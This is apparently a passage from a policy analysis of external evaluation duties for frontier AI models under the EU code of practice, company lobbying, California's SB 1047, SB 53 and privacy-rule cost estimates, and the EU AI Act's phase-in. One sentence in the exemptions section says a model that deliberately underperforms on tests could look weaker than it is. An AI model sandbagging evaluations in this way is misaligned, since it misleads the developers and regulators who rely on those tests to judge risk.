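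### The outside evaluator in four versions

The November draft told developers to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The testers could include third-party evaluators and the AI Office, which is the Commission department that oversees these models. The draft left the meaning of "sufficient" to guidance that the AI Office had yet to write.

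The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) had much more on evaluators' working conditions. Developers would give evaluators enough time, access, engineering help and computing budget, and would work towards grey- and white-box access for more of them. They would also include any reports from outside assessors in a Model Report, where they explain to the AI Office why a model is safe enough to release. But one measure mentioned external evaluators only "where appropriate", so the duty probably already had limits.

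The March draft had separate measures for outside assessment before and after release. In its response, Microsoft treated both as mandatory and asked the drafters to make them optional.

They didn't. Appendix 3.5 of the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own evaluations. It has two exemptions:

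- **A similarly safe model.** The developer needs no outside evaluator if the model is "a similarly safe or safer model" under Appendix 2.
- **No evaluator appointed.** The developer is also exempt if it fails to appoint adequately qualified evaluators even though it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified those it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

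An adequately qualified evaluator has significant expertise in the risk, has skill and experience in testing models, and keeps information secure. Evaluators must agree to protect any confidential business information they need, and must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management. The 20 business days for the evaluation itself are an example of adequate time for most tests, so a developer could argue for fewer.

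A separate measure requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. Similarly safe models are exempt from this measure too, but failing to find an evaluator before release doesn't exempt a developer from it.

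### How far the exemptions reach

To count as similarly safe, a model must be compared with a "safe reference model" that either was on the market before the code came out or has gone through the code's full risk assessment. The new model may score at most negligibly higher than the reference on short tests of general and dangerous abilities. The developer also must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk.

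This is a sensible form of phased adoption by capability. But the developer runs the comparison, and a model that deliberately does badly on tests could look like a weaker one. The code tells developers to use test methods that make this less likely, though nobody can yet rule it out.

The exemption also allows dangerous capabilities to increase gradually without outside evaluation. Developers may disregard minor capability increases that don't materially increase the risk, and Appendix 2 doesn't require the reference model to have been evaluated by outsiders. Suppose a reference model scores 60% on a test of dangerous abilities, and each new model scores two points more and becomes the reference for the next. After five models the score is 70%, and no outsider has tested any of them. A developer acting in good faith should notice the increase, but drafters could prevent this by requiring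 developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

The exemption for a failed search depends on why the search failed. A developer might find no evaluator because none exists, or because the developer offered too little access or demanded a veto over publication. The developer has to justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask what terms it offered evaluators. Strict qualifications for evaluators would make the exemption easier to use, because fewer evaluators would meet them. Companies that object to strict qualifications are therefore arguing, perhaps unintentionally, to make the exemption harder to use.

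### What Microsoft and Google objected to

Germany's lobby register identifies the companies behind three papers on the drafts. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* on 10 February 2025 and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Google's German subsidiary sent the finance ministry *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* on 17 February, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

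Microsoft's broadest objection to the burden of mandatory outside assessment was that it would use up limited risk-management resources without clear value. None of the three papers estimates the hours or money involved. Even a rich company probably faces this trade-off, since the staff who help an outsider set up and debug tests may also be the ones who test the model internally. But to support its objection, Microsoft would have had to show that those staff find more problems when they work without outsiders.

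Both companies also worried about a shortage of evaluators. Microsoft wrote that few experts can assess these risks, and Google expected bottlenecks. The severity of the shortage depends on how many developers the chapter covers, which its drafters assumed would be 5 to 15. Suppose each developer releases two non-exempt models a year, and one team spends 20 business days on each of the four risks that the final code names. At 220 working days a year, the evaluations would occupy about four teams for 5 developers and eleven for 15. The market could supply that many teams within a few years, although releases may come in clusters and few teams can cover all four risks.

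Microsoft objected that there were no agreed criteria for a good evaluator, so early qualification rules might exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds. This is a good reason not to require a PhD, but a weaker one for making outside testing optional, because people learn what makes a good evaluator largely by watching evaluators work. METR's checklist for developers, for example, came out of its early reviews.

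Google warned that third-party assessments could expose sensitive intellectual property. But most of the trade-secret complaints in the three papers concern documents about training data and model design, not outside testing. The final code lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from public summaries, but the AI Office gets the full Model Report unless national security law requires redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for audit reports.

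The most convincing objections concerned duplicated reporting. According to Microsoft's April paper, the March draft required an "adequacy assessment" for each model four weeks after the company first notified the Commission about it. The assessment had to include forecasts of the model's abilities and plans for managing its risks. Training would often be unfinished by then, and the later Model Report would repeat much of the same information, along with test results. The early report could still be useful, because developers use new models internally before release. Without it, the AI Office may not get a detailed account of a model until release day, or up to 15 business days later if the company first sends an interim report.

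Microsoft also objected on legal grounds. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but a recital, which explains the law without creating duties, allows internal or external testing as appropriate. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, published a similar argument that the draft's provisions on external evaluators went beyond the Act. The usual reply is that the code is voluntary, and a developer can refuse to sign it and show compliance in another way. That is fair, but a company that does so gives up the certainty that made the code attractive.

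### Requests and outcomes

The table compares six requests with the final text.

| Request | What the final text does | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make external testing optional (Microsoft) | Requires it, with two exemptions | Refused |
| Remove detailed qualifications for evaluation staff (Microsoft) | Keeps a list but calls it "indicative" | Partly granted |
| Make performance indicators less prescriptive (Microsoft and Google) | Contains no performance indicators | Granted |
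| Make near-miss reports voluntary (Microsoft) | Mentions near misses as possible content of serious-incident reports | Partly granted |
| Remove adequacy assessments of individual models (Microsoft) | Requires only assessments of a company's overall safety framework | Granted |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the required risks (Microsoft) | Keeps it as one of four | Refused |

The refusal on external testing was only partial. Microsoft suggested encouraging outside assessment only when a model poses additional risks, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and the developer can find a qualified assessor. The final exemptions cover models without additional risks and developers that can't find an assessor. Microsoft didn't get an exemption for developers with enough expertise of their own. That exemption would have mattered most to outsiders, because every large developer would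 claim to qualify.

Many measures in the December draft had numerical targets, called performance indicators. For the most serious risks, one target set the engineering hours spent on elicitation (getting a model to show its full abilities) at 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project. The wording didn't make clear whether this meant all the hours on that project or only its elicitation hours. If the project took 40,000 hours, including 4,000 on elicitation, the target could be 30,000 hours or 3,000.

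Microsoft also objected in its February paper that fixed shares of engineering hours would discourage companies from automating the work. This seems right, because a team that halved its hours with better tools would appear to be doing less for safety. Google said more generally that the indicators created perverse incentives. But the drafters also removed the useful targets, including one for other people to reproduce half of the evaluations used as evidence on the gravest risks. The final code requires evaluations to be reproducible but doesn't set a share that anyone must reproduce.

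The staff qualifications were made more specific, then loosened. The December draft asked only for "necessary qualifications". Microsoft's complaint suggests that by March the text gave a PhD as an example. The final list accepts a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, the design of an established evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The list is only indicative, so a company can also argue that a team with none of these is qualified.

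A near miss is a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. If a filter stops a model just before it helps someone attack a power grid, the final code doesn't require the developer to file a separate report. But the developer must update its Model Report if the near miss seriously undermined the argument that the risk was acceptable. Microsoft had argued that near misses were too vaguely defined and went beyond the Act. The compromise reduces paperwork, but near misses are presumably much more common than disasters, so the AI Office loses data that could have shown which safeguards were starting to fail.

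Microsoft objected to repeating adequacy assessments every six months, and later proposed deleting the separate measure and moving its useful parts into other documents. The eventual change was almost exactly what Microsoft had proposed. Companies must now assess their overall framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is failing. They must still update the Model Reports of their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as for a model whose abilities haven't changed.

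Microsoft argued that manipulation depends mainly on the product built around a model. The drafters kept manipulation on the list of named risks but described it as the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. They removed large-scale illegal discrimination, which had been one of the five named risks in December, from the final list of four. Non-discrimination now appears only among the examples developers should draw on when looking for further risks. Neither company's paper had specifically asked for this change, though Google wanted the list limited to risks that developers can reduce at the model level.

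The drafters also loosened the guidance on languages more than Microsoft asked. The December draft had suggested covering major European languages where relevant, and Microsoft wanted developers to test a model only in the languages they claim it supports. The drafters left languages out of the final chapter and told developers only to match their testing to the model's expected use. This could be a serious omission, because Japan's institute found it much easier to override one model's instructions in Japanese than in English.

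The companies were more successful at changing how they would comply than at removing a duty. Six requests are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense because a drafter can drop a badly worded target without conceding the argument, whereas making outside evaluation optional would have removed one of the chapter's main safeguards.

### How others read the drafts

interface (2025), a European think tank, argued nine days after the third draft that stringent third-party assessment was vital to the code's promise. Other groups disagreed about what the draft had done. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, thought it weakened external evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

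Both could be right, because a draft can exempt fewer models while requiring less of each evaluation. Suppose that under one draft outsiders test six of ten models for 20 days each, and under the next they test eight for ten days each. Fewer models are exempt, but total testing time falls from 120 days to 80. Whether the second draft is weaker depends on whether a model that outsiders never examine is more dangerous than one they examine too quickly.

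Industry was also divided. In an open letter, twelve digital associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and said its reporting duties were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts open models, raised almost the opposite concern, that the draft's weaker transparency requirements would hurt smaller organisations. Small companies that build on someone else's model need to know how the developer trained and tested it, so documentation may save them more money than it costs the developer.

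Smaller developers had their own objection about cost. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* disputed the claim that the safety section was friendly to newcomers, arguing that complying would still take significant staff and money. The institute asked the AI Office to assess the continuing costs. The final code lets smaller companies write less detailed Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. These concessions are useful, but they don't reduce the work a thorough test requires.

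Industry received the final text more warmly, but with reservations. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, found it simpler than the early drafts and closer to the Act, but complained that its testing duties were broad and vague. Some of that vagueness comes with flexibility, because replacing a fixed number with "adequate" or "appropriate" gives companies more freedom but less certainty about whether they comply. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Google, when it announced it would sign, said the code had come closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals. Google was still worried about trade secrets and slower approvals.

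### Why a change may have another cause

The drafters may have made some of the changes in the table anyway, or in response to someone else, so the table doesn't measure how well lobbying worked. They heard from hundreds of other respondents, held workshops with developers, and met representatives of EU governments and the European Parliament. They also had to keep the code within the limits of the AI Act. If Microsoft and the Commission's lawyers both objected to a provision, for example, the drafters might have changed it solely because of the lawyers' advice.

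The removal of the performance indicators has at least two possible explanations. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) announced the removal and said the drafters had strengthened the reporting duties instead, but it didn't give a reason. Its list of principles says that measures should be hard to circumvent and should avoid unnecessary proxy metrics. Hours worked are a proxy for thorough testing, so the drafters could have dropped the targets to prevent gaming even if no company had complained about the cost.

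The timing also weakens the case that Microsoft's April paper prompted the change. Written feedback on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and Microsoft sent the paper to a German ministry nine days later. The paper may still have mattered if German officials passed on its arguments, and Microsoft could have made the same points to the drafters earlier. But the idea of an exemption from external evaluation can't have come from the paper, because some exemption must already have existed in March, when the Ada Lovelace Institute commented on how hard it was to use.

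Some success is also likely by chance. Four of the six requests in the table were at least partly successful. If each criterion had an independent 50% chance of becoming softer for reasons unrelated to the companies, four or more would still go the companies' way about one time in three (22/64).

The December draft provides better evidence of influence, because the drafters added notes on what they had changed. An earlier version had required the Model Report to match the documents a company used for its own decisions. Some respondents called this onerous and said it could lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff researched a risk. The drafters reported these objections and removed the requirement. This is the closest the public drafts come to proof of influence, although the drafters didn't specify whether the respondents were companies. The objection about legal departments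 may have been what persuaded them, since strict approval would make safety research harder.

Feedback also made the code stricter in places. After respondents asked for more concrete security measures, the drafters specified a level of protection against well-resourced attackers and said they expected comments on it.

Companies may have influenced a draft even when drafters refused their requests. A company may ask for more than it expects to get, so that the eventual compromise looks like a defeat. Companies can also discourage an idea in a workshop before it reaches any draft. A fairer test of influence would compare the criteria that companies opposed with similar ones that they didn't. Even that could mislead, because companies tend to attack the worst-written criteria, which drafters have their own reasons to fix.

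### How much companies were already doing

A cost objection is stronger when a criterion requires new work. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues partly checked whether the measures in the third draft's safety section would require new work. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for passages related to each measure. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

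The draft's measures mostly resembled things that several leading developers had already promised or reported doing, so it is hard to argue that the draft as a whole was unworkable. This overlap also suggests that the drafters, though they had no earlier standard to work from, could turn the companies' voluntary policies into common rules.

But the mapping is only limited evidence about cost. A relevant passage doesn't show that a company fully meets the measure, and Stelling and colleagues say their report doesn't indicate legal compliance. A policy may also describe plans the company hasn't carried out. And if five of twelve companies do something, it is still new for the other seven. The companies with the least public documentation probably have the most work to do.

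If companies were already doing most of what the code requires, it would change their behavior less. Its main effect would be to stop them from dropping a practice when it becomes inconvenient. That matters especially for outside evaluation, because a developer can give evaluators generous access to one model and, under competitive pressure, only a week with the next. Losing that flexibility is a real burden for developers, but it doesn't appear in a comparison of documents.

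### Outside audits in California

California's legislators considered a similar requirement twice and ended with a weaker one. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, in February 2024. At first it relied on developers to certify their own compliance to a new state agency. Later amendments removed the agency, and the version the legislature passed required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance.

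Most of the public argument was about other parts of the bill, especially developers' liability for harm and whether a state should regulate frontier AI at all. OpenAI, for instance, wanted federal rules instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The veto also ended the audit requirement, but this is poor evidence that the objections to auditing succeeded.

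Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is more informative because it became law without its audit requirement. A version from summer 2025 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, which would have given the market more than four years to prepare. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill in September. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they can comply by truthfully reporting that none were.

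One objection to SB 53, as in Europe, was duplication. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved companies from proving the same thing twice, and the EU code is stricter about outside evaluation than SB 53 turned out to be. But OpenAI's request concerned the whole bill, so it doesn't explain why the audits were dropped.

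An auditor under the California bills would have checked whether a company followed the law or its own safety policy, while an evaluator under the EU code tests the model.

Europe's drafters may have been able to keep their requirement because the code is voluntary. A company that disliked it could decline to sign, and the drafters didn't need a majority of legislators or a governor's signature. California's rule would have bound every large developer, so each objection also threatened the rest of the bill. Dropping the audit, which was still more than four years away, sacrificed little and helped protect the parts that would apply immediately.

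## Estimates of what evaluation requirements cost

Microsoft and Google did not quantify the burden they objected to in the EU code. Regulators sometimes have to estimate such costs. California agencies, for example, must assess the economic effects of any rule with an impact above $50 million, and the state's privacy agency has published an unusually detailed assessment.

### How an analyst builds an estimate

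An analyst multiplies the number of firms a rule covers by the cost per firm. The cost per firm is staff hours times an hourly wage, plus fees for outside experts, less the share of the work that companies already do. If the requirement recurs every year, each later year adds a fraction of the first year's cost:

First-year cost = N × (h × w + F) × (1 − s)

Ten-year cost = first-year cost × (1 + 9r)

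N is the number of firms, h the hours, w the wage, F the outside fees, s the share of the work already done, and r the cost of a later year as a fraction of the first year's.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assessment takes 100 hours at $80 an hour and an outside expert charges $12,000, for a total of $20,000. If companies already do a quarter of the work, each pays an extra $15,000. If each later year costs 20% as much as the first (r = 0.2), the ten-year cost is 2.8 times the first year's.

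| Version of the rule | Firms | First year | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every firm that uses automated decisions | 20,000 | $300 million | $840 million |
| Only firms that use them for hiring or lending | 2,000 | $30 million | $84 million |
| The narrow version with twice the staff hours | 2,000 | $42 million | $118 million |

Doubling the staff hours raises the total cost by 40%, while narrowing the rule cuts it by 90%. Exempting firms would therefore reduce the total much more than simplifying the assessment would, but each firm still covered pays the same $15,000 as before.

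### California's first estimate

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover automated decisions about people, privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, which check how well a company protects personal data. The rules don't require anyone to test the safety of an AI model, but they are a good case study because the agency published its assumptions both before and after industry objected.

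Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) made the first estimate for the agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. No database lists the firms that California's privacy law covers, so they used industry statistics to estimate that there are 52,326. About 27,000 of these are smaller firms that might handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year. They deliberately counted every firm in the relevant industries, and note that excluding those with fewer than five employees would reduce the 27,000 to 5,541.

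Some requirements cost very little. Adding a privacy link inside an app takes a developer half an hour and costs $45.57. About 14,600 firms would have had to do it, at a total cost of roughly $670,000. Audits were by far the largest expense. The hours and rates below came from conversations with industry experts, and the last column is calculated for a company of the size shown.

| Annual revenue | Firms | Hours × rate | First audit | Share of revenue |
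| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $100 million | 18,409 | 750 × $75 (own staff) | $56,250 | 0.19% at $30 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 6,195 | 1,000 × $150 (small audit firm) | $150,000 | 0.03% at $500 million |
| Over $1 billion | 563 | 1,250 × $290 (leading audit firm) | $362,500 | 0.007% at $5 billion |

Nobody knew how many firms used the technology in the ways covered by the rules on automated decisions, so Behnke and colleagues calculated the cost of those rules for 25%, 50% and 100% of firms. The average was $835 million in the first year, out of $3.5 billion for the whole package.

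### Who objected and what the agency removed

Business groups, lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed the agency to retreat. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* quotes the governor's warning that the rules could "impose substantial costs". In a February 2025 letter, 18 state legislators questioned the projected costs and the agency's authority to regulate AI, as National Law Review reported. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) cites the lead signer as saying that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter. The Chamber had also commissioned a memo attacking the agency's estimate, so the letter and the memo were not independent objections.

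In May 2025 the agency restricted its automated-decision rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. Profiling for advertising, profiling in public places and the training of automated systems no longer brought a company under these rules. The agency also deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence".

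Another deletion is more relevant to evaluation standards. Originally, for certain uses, a company could avoid offering people an opt-out only if it had evaluated the technology to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate. The final rules keep the condition that the technology work and not unlawfully discriminate, but they no longer require the evaluation. This saves money, but a system's failure to meet the condition may go unnoticed until someone complains.

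IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the industry group TechNet still found the rules too broad and the estimated benefits overstated. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, complained that the agency had removed key protections after intense lobbying.

### Why the estimate fell by half

The ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Narrower rules explain only part of the decrease.

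The estimated cost of the automated-decision rules fell because the agency expected fewer firms to bear it. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway* (2025) reports that the changes reduced businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. Those figures match the automated-decision rules alone, not the $3.5 billion package. The original average implied about 30,500 firms at about $27,300 each. The agency now expected 5,233 firms, or 10% of the total, which gives $143 million at the same cost per firm. The 10% is the agency's own judgement about how businesses use the technology, and a true share of 20% would double the cost.

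The estimated cost of audits, which make up 71% of the final ten-year cost, fell for different reasons. The agency removed some paperwork and estimated that an audit would take 25% fewer hours. It also extended a 30% discount to every firm. Behnke and colleagues had applied this discount only to firms that already used a recognised security framework to assess themselves. They estimated that only 10% of firms with revenue under $100 million did so. The agency reasoned that existing law already required reasonable security, so all firms should be using a framework.

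The two changes reduce the original estimate for a first round of audits from $2.05 billion to $1.14 billion. The new assumption accounts for roughly half of that reduction, although it doesn't save any company any work. The change is defensible because analysts normally leave out the cost of obeying older laws. But a firm that has neglected its security will still have to pay the full cost, whichever law requires the work.

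### How the agency estimated the benefits

The agency put a dollar value on only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime from the audits and risk assessments. The calculation for 2036 had three steps:

1. Behnke and colleagues extended the trend in Californian losses reported to the FBI from seven types of cybercrime, which gave $105.2 billion.
2. They multiplied this by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime.
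3. They assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of losses, for a benefit of $66.3 billion.

The 12.6% figure comes from an IBM report in which data breaches cost organisations with poor compliance that much more than average. These organisations may differ from others in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what an audit would achieve.

The first step also contains a mistake, which Genest and Williams (2024) found in their memo for the Chamber, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*. Losses from fraudulent business emails rose about 4.6-fold over seven years, or 24% a year. Behnke and colleagues miscounted the period as eight years, divided the total increase by eight to get 45% a year, and then compounded that rate. Over a decade, 24% growth multiplies losses by about 9 and 45% growth by about 40. With corrected rates for all seven crimes, the projected losses for 2036 fall from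 $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

The Chamber's consultants had an interest in finding errors, but they were right about this one. However, their conclusion that the rules would cause a substantial net loss doesn't follow from it. With the other two steps unchanged, the corrected benefit in 2036 is about $5.8 billion, and under the original estimate the rules would have cost about $0.5 billion a year by then. Preventing 1% of losses would cover that cost. If all losses were reported, the rules would have to prevent about 5% of them.

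The agency's estimate of the benefits over ten years rose from $186 billion to $282 billion in the final version, even though it had weakened and delayed the rules. The increase is probably due to the period covered, which moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, because 2037 alone contributes $111 billion. Such fast growth in the benefits suggests the agency had kept the faulty rates.

In its official review, the California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the method and questioned the economy-wide projections, such as a rise of nearly 36% in investment, but didn't mention the growth rates. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* also gives a cost of $7.8 billion for a "less stringent" alternative, compared with $4.8 billion for the final rules. The agency apparently took the alternative's figures from the earlier estimate, so the comparison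 mixes two sets of assumptions.

### Audit deadlines by revenue

The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have longer to complete their first audit. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, they must certify it by these dates:

| Annual revenue | First certification due |
| --- | --- |
| Over $100 million | 1 April 2028 |
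| $50 million to $100 million | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 1 April 2030 |

Smaller firms therefore get up to two extra years, and auditors have time to hire before the largest group of clients arrives. StateScoop's *California approves new privacy rules for automated decision-making software* explains that companies can also reuse an audit done for another purpose if it meets California's requirements. The staggered start also lowers the ten-year estimate, because a firm that starts in 2030 pays for fewer audits in that period.

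### The dispute over the EU AI Act

Europe had a similar argument in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. A study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost up to €29,277 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17%. A company without a quality management system (company-wide procedures) would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

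The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives some funding from technology companies, drew on these figures to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It also warned that a small company deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, which is about the cost of setting up the most expensive quality management system and running it for a year.

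Members of the original study team replied that the 17% was a maximum, for companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. It also applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. If high-risk systems account for 10% of AI spending, a 17% cost on them adds 1.7% to total AI spending. The Commission's own estimate for the same €170,000 system was much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It listed human oversight separately, as a cost to the system's users.

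These estimates are too old to be of much use for frontier models. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, and the EU has since postponed some of the duties whose costs the study estimated. In November 2025 the Commission estimated that changes to several digital laws would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That forecast also covers rules on data and cybersecurity, and it doesn't include figures for what any company has spent complying with the AI Act.

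### What it costs to evaluate an advanced model

Public figures cover only some of the costs of evaluation, and computing costs are the best documented. In 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks. Researchers at Princeton spent about $40,000 that year on 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks from nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt. Longer tasks and more attempts cost more, but automated tests like these are cheap for any company that can afford to train a frontier model.

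People probably cost more. If four evaluators spend 20 business days testing a model for one risk, their 640 hours would cost $96,000 to $186,000 at the outside auditors' rates in the California estimate. Testing for all four risks named in the EU code would cost about $380,000 to $740,000. Specialists in AI or biology may well charge more than cybersecurity auditors. Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for their most basic audit of a company is similar, at $300,000 to $600,000, although such an audit covers different work.

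There seem to be no public figures for the time a developer's staff spend helping evaluators, or for the total fees of the outside experts who write and grade dangerous-capability tests. Developers also don't pay some of the costs. For example, METR's donors fund its evaluations, but this arrangement would be hard to extend to every developer a law might cover.

The cost of delay is also unknown, and it could exceed all the other costs. If a developer expects a new model to earn $5 million a day and testing delays its release by four weeks, $140 million in revenue is postponed. The actual loss would be smaller, because some customers will buy later and much of the testing can overlap with the developer's own. But if delays cost anywhere near this much, letting evaluators start earlier would save a developer far more than hiring cheaper evaluators.

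France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice for evaluators who don't have the resources to test everything. As UK AISI summarises it, they should first work out which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, test in more depth only where those find something, and state the limits of the work in their report. The advice contains no cost figures. As a hypothetical example, if a light test takes two days, a full test takes 20, and 30% of models need both, the average is eight days per model. The time saved is worthwhile only if the light test catches the dangerous models, and one that missed a fifth of them would be a poor choice for the gravest risks.

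### Small firms, practice and exaggeration

California's numbers support the claim that costs fall hardest on small firms. As a share of revenue, an audit costs the $30 million company in the table about 26 times as much as the $5 billion one. This ratio depends on the assumption that the largest companies need only two-thirds more hours than the smallest group. The assumption is plausible, since a small firm also has to learn the rules and write the procedures, but nobody has checked it against real audits. The disparity matters less for frontier models, because few small firms build them.

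The evidence that costs fall with practice is weaker. Behnke and colleagues assumed that each later year would cost 15% to 30% of the first, citing the lower cost of renewing other security certificates. Some of that saving should carry over to AI. Deciding what to test took up much of the time in Singapore's pilot, and a company needn't repeat all of that work for the same chatbot. But new models make old tests useless, as happened with UK AISI's simulated network. If later years cost 60% of the first instead of 20%, the ten-year cost of the narrow rule in the invented example rises from $84 million to $192 million.

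Without records of what companies later paid, it is hard to tell whether they overstate costs. The best evidence comes from other fields. In 2000, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared forecasts with results for more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules, mostly American, and found that regulators tended to overestimate total costs. Companies that predicted even higher costs were probably further off. But AI evaluation has no long record of its own, and a new kind of test could turn out to be harder than expected.

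In the Chamber's memo, Genest and Williams correctly noted that the agency had left employee benefits out of staff costs. They then added 30% to the whole estimate, an increase of more than $1 billion. But about $1 billion of the original estimate was outside auditors' fees, which already allowed for overheads and profit. Adding 30% to only the rest gives an increase of about $0.7 billion. Genest and Williams also warned that discouraging even a small fraction of AI adoption could cost tens of billions of dollars a year, but they offered no evidence that the rules would discourage that much.

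The agency also had a stake, since it was defending its own rules, and its overstatement of the benefits is a larger error than any in the Chamber's cost figures. Data from audits could settle some of these disputes from 2028. The certification form records who completed the audit and which period it covered, but not what it cost. If the agency added questions about hours and fees, it could correct its estimate before the smallest firms have to comply.

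## What happened when requirements were phased in

California's first privacy audits are due in 2028, so the state's cost estimates are still forecasts. Other phased requirements have reached their original start dates, and lawmakers postponed or narrowed most of them.

The largest example is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which have sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. High-risk systems built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, had another year. An amendment that took effect six days before the 2026 date postponed both deadlines.

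### Why late standards mattered

The Act requires the developer of a hiring tool to manage risks, keep logs and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or what score is enough. Harmonised standards were meant to supply much of that detail, and developers who followed them would be presumed to comply.

The duties could legally have started without the standards, because following the standards is voluntary. But each developer would have had to interpret the Act alone, and perhaps rebuild its procedures when the standards arrived. Developers of some biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they follow harmonised standards or a substitute issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, and governments were also late in setting up the system for approving those assessors.

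The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Act wasn't final until 2024, so the drafters spent their first year writing standards for a law that could still change. They missed the deadline, and the Commission updated its request in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides published by the Council of the EU give August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the earlier one would have given the drafters only two more months, but they missed the later date too.

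CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote. They had also stopped registering proposals for unrelated AI standards, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

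These measures saved time partly by disadvantaging outsiders who rely on the enquiry. When CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they hold comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Even if a comment exposes a bad criterion, companies might therefore start to follow that criterion before it is changed.

### A start date that depends on readiness

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the high-risk duties to the availability of support. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it would first have confirmed that enough standards, guidelines or similar tools were ready. The duties would then have started six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for systems in products. If the Commission never confirmed this, they would have started anyway on final backstop dates:

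Start for stand-alone systems = the earlier of (confirmation + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

Start for systems in products = the earlier of (confirmation + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

| Commission confirms readiness | Stand-alone systems start | Systems in products start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
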